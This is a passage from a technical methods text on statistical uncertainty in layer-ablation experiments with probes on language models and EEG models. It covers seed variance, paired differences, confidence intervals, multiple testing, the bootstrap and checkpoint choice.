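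Iterated deletion can also be applied to layers by refitting the probe after each removal, finding the remaining layer whose removal lowers performance most, and removing that one next. For 36 layers this takes about 670 training runs per seed. The point at which performance falls shows how many layers can replace one another. If a single remaining layer still predicts well, as in the 36-layer example, redundancy is widespread and the procedure can't assign the signal to any particular depth.

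Deleting a direction leaves the rest of the layer, where the information may survive in another direction or in a form that no linear probe can read. If a whole layer is removed from the read-out, any surviving information must be in the other layers. Redundancy at one level doesn't imply redundancy at the other. In the small transformer on Dyck, all four attention heads in the first layer attended to the brackets in nearly the same way, so Jiang concluded that no single head was necessary. Yet deleting 32 of the layer's 128 directions removed 83% of the model's accuracy above chance, while deleting 32 random directions removed 4%. Jiang's conclusion about the heads is based on their attention patterns, since this comparison didn't remove any heads.

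Jiang's results about what a model needs don't apply to the layer-mixing probe. Jiang deleted directions while the model was running, whereas removing a layer from the read-out leaves the model's computation unchanged.

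## What variation across random seeds shows

A leave-one-out difference from one trained probe may be partly due to chance, because training involves random choices. A seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, determines these choices. Kyriakou and colleagues therefore train each probe with ten seeds and plot the mean Δ for every window of layers, with whiskers of one standard deviation on each side. The variation across seeds shows how much Δ depends on the random choices, but not how much it depends on anything that stayed the same in all ten runs.

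### What changes with the seed

*Shared Doubt* doesn't list what changes from one seed to the next, but its appendices and results make a fairly good reconstruction possible.

| Source of variation | Changes with the seed? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values of v | Yes | Random draws from a standard normal distribution |
| Starting layer weights | No | Always equal |
| Order of training examples | Probably | Training uses batches of four |
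| Shuffles in representation ablation | Probably | A random permutation for each layer |
| Learning rate and penalty | Probably not | One published setting per configuration |
| Training and test questions | Apparently not | Results vary too little |
| The language model's answers | Apparently not | Same evidence, but less conclusive |

The size of the spread is the evidence for the last two rows. For Qwen3 on Global-MMLU, the standard deviation of the French AUROC over seeds rounds to 0.00 when the probe reads the last answer token. The French test set has about 628 questions, and drawing a new test set for each seed would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 0.02. The ten seeds must therefore share their test questions.

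The spread across seeds probably leaves out the variation that comes from generating the answers. Kyriakou and colleagues sampled the answers from both language models at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7, so the wording is partly random. At a temperature of zero, a model would always output the most likely token. Generating the answers again would change some of them, along with their hidden states and labels.

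Even the starting values of v may have little direct effect. The optimiser, AdamW, shrinks v at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the penalty strength. With the published settings and batches of four, this shrinking alone would reduce the starting values by a factor of more than 100 million over a full training run. Most of the difference between seeds probably comes from the order of the examples and from how the layer weights changed early in training, since no penalty shrinks those weights.

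Seed variance can also mean that training stopped early. If the layer weights stay equal, as in the uniform probe, the training loss has a single minimum, so training that reached it would produce the same probe from every seed. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) trained probes to detect seizures from the internal features of models for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. When they fitted logistic regression to full convergence on the features of an unadapted model, every seed gave identical scores. They count these as one shared baseline, since repeating a deterministic calculation adds no evidence. A probe that also learns its layer weights may have more than one minimum, so its seeds could differ even after complete training.

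### Computing Δ within each seed

An experimenter should subtract the ablated score from the intact score of the same trained probe, and only then summarise over seeds. An invented example with three seeds shows why:

| Seed | Intact AUROC | Ablated AUROC | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.790 | 0.776 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.785 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.810 | 0.794 | 0.016 |

The intact scores have a standard deviation of 0.010 and the ablated scores one of 0.009. Someone who compared only these two summaries, 0.800 ± 0.010 and 0.785 ± 0.009, might conclude that the drop is within the noise. But every probe lost about the same amount, and the standard deviation of Δ is only 0.001. In general,

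Var(Δ) = Var(intact) + Var(ablated) − 2 Cov(intact, ablated)

The covariance is large when a seed that produces a good intact probe also produces a good ablated one. This is likely for a frozen ablation, because both versions use the same trained coefficients. Refitting weakens this relationship because training proceeds differently, even if the new probe starts from the same v and is trained on the examples in the same order. Δ will therefore usually vary more between seeds with refitting than with a frozen ablation.

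Pairing is especially useful for calibration in unseen languages, where the intact probes differ most across seeds. For Llama on MKQA, the French-trained probe that reads the last answer token has a Japanese AUROC of 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.01, but an ECE of 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The seed has little effect on how well the probe ranks Japanese answers, but a larger effect on how confident it is. One likely reason is that two versions of v can fit the French labels equally well yet give Japanese answers different offsets.

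Testing a probe in several languages doesn't add independent runs. Ten probes tested in five languages give 50 values of Δ, but each group of five comes from a single probe and parallel questions. Averaging over languages within each seed is safer and leaves ten numbers. In their main comparisons, Johny and Sankoorikal similarly average over three seeds within each of five divisions of the patients, then calculate intervals from the five averages.

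### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

The standard deviation s describes how far individual seeds lie from their mean. It doesn't shrink systematically as the number of seeds n grows. The standard error, s/√n, describes the uncertainty of the mean itself. A 95% confidence interval for the mean is

mean Δ ± t × s/√n

where t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 2.26 for ten seeds, so the interval is the mean ± 0.72 standard deviations. The width of the interval, in standard deviations, depends strongly on n:

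| Seeds | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.48 standard deviations |
| 5 | ± 1.24 |
| 10 | ± 0.72 |
| 20 | ± 0.47 |

A whisker of one standard deviation is therefore shorter than the 95% interval for five seeds and longer than the 95% interval for ten. It isn't a significance test in either case. Suppose a window has a mean Δ of 0.006 and a standard deviation of 0.007 over ten seeds. The whiskers run from −0.001 to 0.013 and cross zero, but the 95% interval, from 0.001 to 0.011, does not.

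Someone who plans to train and use a single probe needs the range in which a new seed's Δ is likely to fall, not just the mean. For ten seeds, this range is the mean ± 2.37 standard deviations, or −0.011 to 0.023 in the same example. Because the range includes negative values, a new probe might do better without the window, even though the window helps on average.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that a window is unimportant, since it may also include sizeable effects. To support a claim of no effect, an experimenter can use an equivalence test, which involves choosing the largest difference that would be negligible and checking whether the whole 90% interval lies within that distance of zero. Johny and Sankoorikal used this test to study whether extra training on unlabelled EEG improved two models' features, with a margin of 3 AUROC points on a scale of 0 to 100. On one fixed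 split of the patients, CBraMod's mean gain was 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.04, well within the margin. BIOT's mean gain was −0.6 points, with an interval from −3.8 to 2.6. Neither model showed a gain, but they could conclude that any effect was negligible only for CBraMod.

The conclusion depends on the margin. With better-tuned probes, 12 of the 18 comparisons passed with a margin of 3 points, 6 with 2 points and only 2 with 1 point. Many windows in a layer ablation have a Δ well below 0.01, or 1 point on this scale, so a margin of 3 points would make nearly every layer look dispensable. The experimenter needs to choose a margin that suits the size of the effects under study, before seeing the results.

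### Testing many windows at once

If an experimenter tests all 34 windows in a 36-layer probe at the 5% level and none has any effect, 1.7 will still look significant on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 83%. *Shared Doubt* has eight configurations, four metrics and two kinds of ablation, so testing every window gives about 2,000 combinations, even before separating the languages. About 100 of those would pass an uncorrected test by chance alone.

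The tests aren't independent, which makes false alarms harder to recognise. Neighbouring windows share two of their three layers, so a large Δ that arises by chance in one tends to appear in the next as well. The false alarms then form a run of adjacent layers and look like a real feature of the network.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 34 windows and ten seeds, it widens each interval from 0.72 to about 1.4 standard deviations. It is too strict when the tests are strongly correlated. A sign-flipping test takes the correlation into account:

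1. For each seed, keep the whole profile of Δ over all windows together.
2. Pick some of the seeds and reverse the sign of every Δ in their profiles.
3. Compute the t statistic for each window and record the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat for all 1,024 ways of choosing signs for ten seeds.
5. Treat a window as significant if its actual t statistic is larger in absolute value than 95% of the recorded maxima.

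If a window has no effect, a positive Δ should be as likely as a negative one of the same size, so flipping the signs of the observed Δs gives results that chance could have produced. The method needs enough seeds, because with five there are only 32 sign patterns and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. Johny and Sankoorikal note that no such test on their five patient splits could reach 0.05.

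Often the question is about a group of windows, such as whether the middle layers matter more than the others. An experimenter can define "middle" in advance, subtract the average Δ of the other windows from the average Δ of the middle ones within each seed, and test the ten differences once, so no correction for 34 tests is needed. Choosing the boundaries after looking at the profile would bring back the multiple-testing problem.

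### How much the layer weights vary

The learned layer weights differ considerably between seeds. Kyriakou and colleagues trained probes in all six languages and compared the standard deviation of the layer weights across training languages with the standard deviation across seeds. The last column below corrects for seed noise.

| Dataset and model | Over languages | Over seeds | Ratio | Ratio without seed noise |
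|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKQA, Llama | 0.0083 | 0.0118 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| MKQA, Qwen3 | 0.0045 | about 0.009 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Global-MMLU, Llama | 0.0041 | 0.0082 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Global-MMLU, Qwen3 | 0.0102 | 0.0121 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The average layer weight is 0.031 in Llama and 0.028 in Qwen3. The standard deviation of a layer's weight across seeds is between a quarter and nearly half of that average, so a layer's exact weight in a single training run means little.

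All four ratios are below 1, and Kyriakou and colleagues infer that the pattern of weights is largely independent of the training language. This inference depends on whether they averaged the ten seeds for each language before comparing languages, which they don't say. If they did, the averaging would have removed most of the seed noise from the standard deviation across languages but not from the one across seeds. With no language effect, the expected ratio would then be about 1/√10, or 0.32, and every observed ratio is well above that.

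The last column assumes this averaging. The variance of the averaged weights over languages is then the true language variance plus a tenth of the seed variance, so

ratio without seed noise = √(ratio² − 1/10)

On this assumption, changing the language has between 37% and 78% of the effect of changing the seed. This is a moderate effect that ten seeds per language could detect.

If they instead used one seed per language, the expected ratio without a language effect would be close to 1, and ratios as low as 0.49 would need another explanation. Reusing the same seeds in every language could explain such low ratios, because the languages would then share some of the seed noise, which would cancel out. Averaging over seeds seems more likely, since the appendix describes the seed figure as the variation of a single probe's profile. A ratio below 1 doesn't show that language hardly matters in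 either case.

The correlations between languages are better evidence for a shared pattern. The rank correlation between two languages' weight profiles averages 0.69 over all pairs and datasets, though it falls to 0.25 for one pair with Qwen3 on MKQA. Interpreting these numbers requires knowing how well profiles from the same language correlate when only the seeds differ. An experimenter could split the ten French seeds into two groups of five, average the profiles in each group, and correlate the two averages. If that correlation were only 0.75, an average of 0.69 between languages would be almost as high as the noise allows, whereas a correlation of 0.98 would mean that the languages clearly differ.

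The probe's weights vary widely across seeds, but its performance is very stable. In all eight configurations, the French AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.01 or less across seeds. This is expected if redundant layers let different weightings produce nearly the same ranking. The variation in weights still affects the ablations, because a window's Δ depends on how much weight the probe gave it with that seed.

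### Uncertainty from the test questions

All ten probes answer the same test questions, so an unusually easy or difficult set shifts all ten AUROCs together. The spread over seeds doesn't include this error. A formula that James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published in 1982 estimates it for an AUROC of A, with n₁ correct and n₀ incorrect answers:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

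Q₁ is the probability that two random correct answers both score above a random incorrect one, and Q₂ is the probability that a random correct answer scores above two random incorrect ones. Common approximations are Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

For Qwen3 on the French part of Global-MMLU, A is 0.78 and the model answers 27% of the 628 test questions correctly, which gives about 170 correct and 458 incorrect answers. Q₁ is 0.639, Q₂ is 0.684, and the standard error is 0.023. The 95% interval for the AUROC is therefore about 0.74 to 0.82, while the published table gives 0.78 ± 0.00. The two are consistent because the table's spread measures only variation from retraining on the same data, and training more seeds would not change the standard error.

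Variation across seeds can be larger than the sampling error from the test questions. On MKQA in Japanese, the French-trained Qwen3 probe has an AUROC of 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.04 over seeds. If the test set has about 780 questions, 12% of which the model answers correctly, the standard error from sampling the questions is about 0.03. An interval for a single probe's AUROC would have to include both sources of variation.

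Johny and Sankoorikal found an extreme case when they compared two versions of BIOT, one adapted from random starting weights and one from pretrained weights. On the usual split of the EEG data, which tests on only two patients, the randomly initialised version did better by 35.8 AUROC points, with a 95% interval of 33.0 to 38.5 over five seeds. When they rotated all the patients through the test set in five groups, the mean advantage was 0.2 points, with an interval from −16.8 to 17.1. They had also corrected the labels, but training the probe with corrected labels on the original split still left an advantage of 30.9 points, so the choice of test patients mattered far more. The narrow interval over seeds was accurate for the two original test patients but gave almost no information about the advantage on other patients.

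They cite *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier and colleagues, 2021) on the variance that can't be seen from a single split. Changing the split also changes the training data, which adds variation. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied this added variation for linear classifiers that separate one layer's activations for a concept, such as stripes, from its activations for randomly chosen reference examples. They proved, under some technical conditions, that the variance of the learned direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of reference examples, and their experiments roughly matched this result. Averaging over s independent samples of references divides the variance by s. Averaging over ten seeds of the confidence probe does not reduce the variance due to the choice of training data,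 because all ten are trained on the same French questions.

Repeated splits need some care because their training sets overlap, so the results aren't independent. Nadeau and Bengio (2003) proposed a correction, which Johny and Sankoorikal apply. It replaces the usual variance of the mean, s²/k for k splits, with

s² × (1/k + test examples / training examples)

*Shared Doubt* uses 70% of its data for training and 15% for testing. With ten random splits in those proportions, the corrected interval would be about 1.8 times as wide as the ordinary one. The correction can change a conclusion. One of the EEG comparisons showed a gain of 1.7 points with an ordinary interval of 0.1 to 3.3, but the corrected interval ran from −1.0 to 4.4, which includes zero.

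### Why Δ can be more precise than AUROC

A standard error of 0.023 might seem to rule out any conclusion about a Δ of 0.01. But the intact and ablated probes answer the same questions, and a set that happens to be easy for one is usually easy for the other. If both AUROCs have the same standard error and their errors have a correlation of r, then

SE(Δ) = SE(AUROC) × √(2(1 − r))

With separate test sets, the correlation r would be zero and the standard error of Δ would be 0.032. The standard error falls to 0.007 at r = 0.95 and to 0.003 at r = 0.99. An r near 0.99 is plausible because removing three of 36 layers from a redundant probe changes the ranking very little. A Δ of 0.01 would then be about three standard errors from zero, but at r = 0.95 it would be well within the noise.

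The correlation has to come from the data, and a bootstrap can provide the standard error without calculating it separately. The bootstrap imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. For a frozen linear probe, the experimenter stores every layer's score for each test question and seed, then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw as many questions as the test set contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
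2. Draw ten seeds with replacement from the ten trained probes.
3. For each drawn seed, compute the intact and ablated metrics on the drawn questions, and subtract.
4. Average Δ over the drawn seeds, separately for each window.
5. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results for each window.

The experimenter must use the same drawn questions for the intact probe, every window and every seed. Otherwise the errors don't cancel and the intervals are much too wide. In a multilingual study with parallel questions, the experimenter should also draw all language versions of a question together, since a question that is hard in French is probably hard in Spanish too.

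A small extension of the bootstrap gives intervals meant to cover all the windows at once. In each repetition, the experimenter divides every window's deviation from its original Δ by that window's bootstrap standard error and records the largest absolute value. The experimenter then computes the intervals using the 95th percentile of these maxima in place of the usual 1.96.

This bootstrap has only ten seeds to resample, and Johny and Sankoorikal warn that their bootstrap intervals are too narrow with five units. ECE needs extra caution because repeated questions make its bins noisier, which tends to raise it in every resample. The bootstrap also reuses the trained probes, so its intervals apply only to probes trained on these particular French questions.

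### When the chosen layer changes between seeds

Results across seeds are harder to interpret when the experimenter selects a layer separately for each seed and then measures an effect there. Jiang, who deleted a probe's direction from a running model, notes a problem with measuring the drop at the layer where the probe reads best. In the small transformer trained to track bracket depth, probes could read the answer almost perfectly from the first layer onward. When several layers tie, the program's tie-breaking rule picks the layer, so the measured drop depends on that rule instead of on the model.

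An invented example shows how this distorts a summary. Suppose deleting the probe's direction lowers the model's accuracy by 30% at one layer and not at all at a second. The probes at both layers are perfectly accurate, except that in two of four seeds the probe at the first layer misclassifies one example. The program therefore selects the second layer in those two seeds and the first in the others. The four drops are 30%, 30%, 0% and 0%, with a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 17%. Neither layer has a drop of 15%, and the model may not have varied between seeds. Reporting each layer's mean drop across seeds would have shown two stable results.

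More data doesn't necessarily fix this kind of problem. Wenkmann and Garreau found a similar problem in a score that counts how many inputs respond positively to a concept. When an input's true response is exactly zero, tiny errors in the learned direction determine whether it counts as positive. The errors shrink as the sample grows, but the sign remains random, so the score can keep varying even when the direction barely changes.

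The location of the largest Δ in a layer ablation has the same weakness. On a plateau of overlapping windows, the peak can move from seed to seed without any real change in the profile. The experimenter can measure this movement with the bootstrap by recording the peak window in every repetition. Reporting that the peak fell between layers 14 and 19 in 95% of repetitions is more informative than naming one window.

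The choice of checkpoint, the saved state of a model after a given round of training, can also distort a result. Johny and Sankoorikal reran an experiment with BIOT that compared adapting the last block, the last two blocks or all blocks. The original study calls this a layer ablation, although it removes no layers. It had reported almost equal AUROCs of 88.67, 88.44 and 88.60, and they counted the pattern as reproduced if all three of their averages came within 2 points. They used five seeds for each version and read the results at two points in training:

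| Blocks adapted | Original | Rerun, best validation epoch | Rerun, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 88.67 | 86.08 | 88.59 |
| Last two | 88.44 | 88.45 | 88.39 |
| All | 88.60 | 88.07 | 87.91 |

The pattern held at the last epoch but not at the epoch with the best validation score, because of a single run. When only the last block was adapted, the checkpoint kept for seed 123 came from the first epoch and scored 76.67, while the other four seeds scored between 88.10 and 88.69. The validation set had only 100 seizure examples among about 23,000, so a plausible explanation is that the first epoch's validation score was high by chance.

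The average of 86.08 does not describe any of the five runs. Its 95% interval, calculated as above, would run from about 79.5 to 92.6, with an upper end well above every observed score. The t-interval assumes roughly normal variation, which poorly describes four good runs and one failure. Plotting the individual seeds would have made the problem obvious.

Dropping seed 123 would be wrong when measuring how the whole procedure performs, because the procedure can select a bad checkpoint. The last epoch is more informative about whether the number of adapted blocks matters. Fixing the seed wouldn't have removed all the randomness. When Johny and Sankoorikal ran the released code twice with the same seed, the AUROC changed by 0.71 points.
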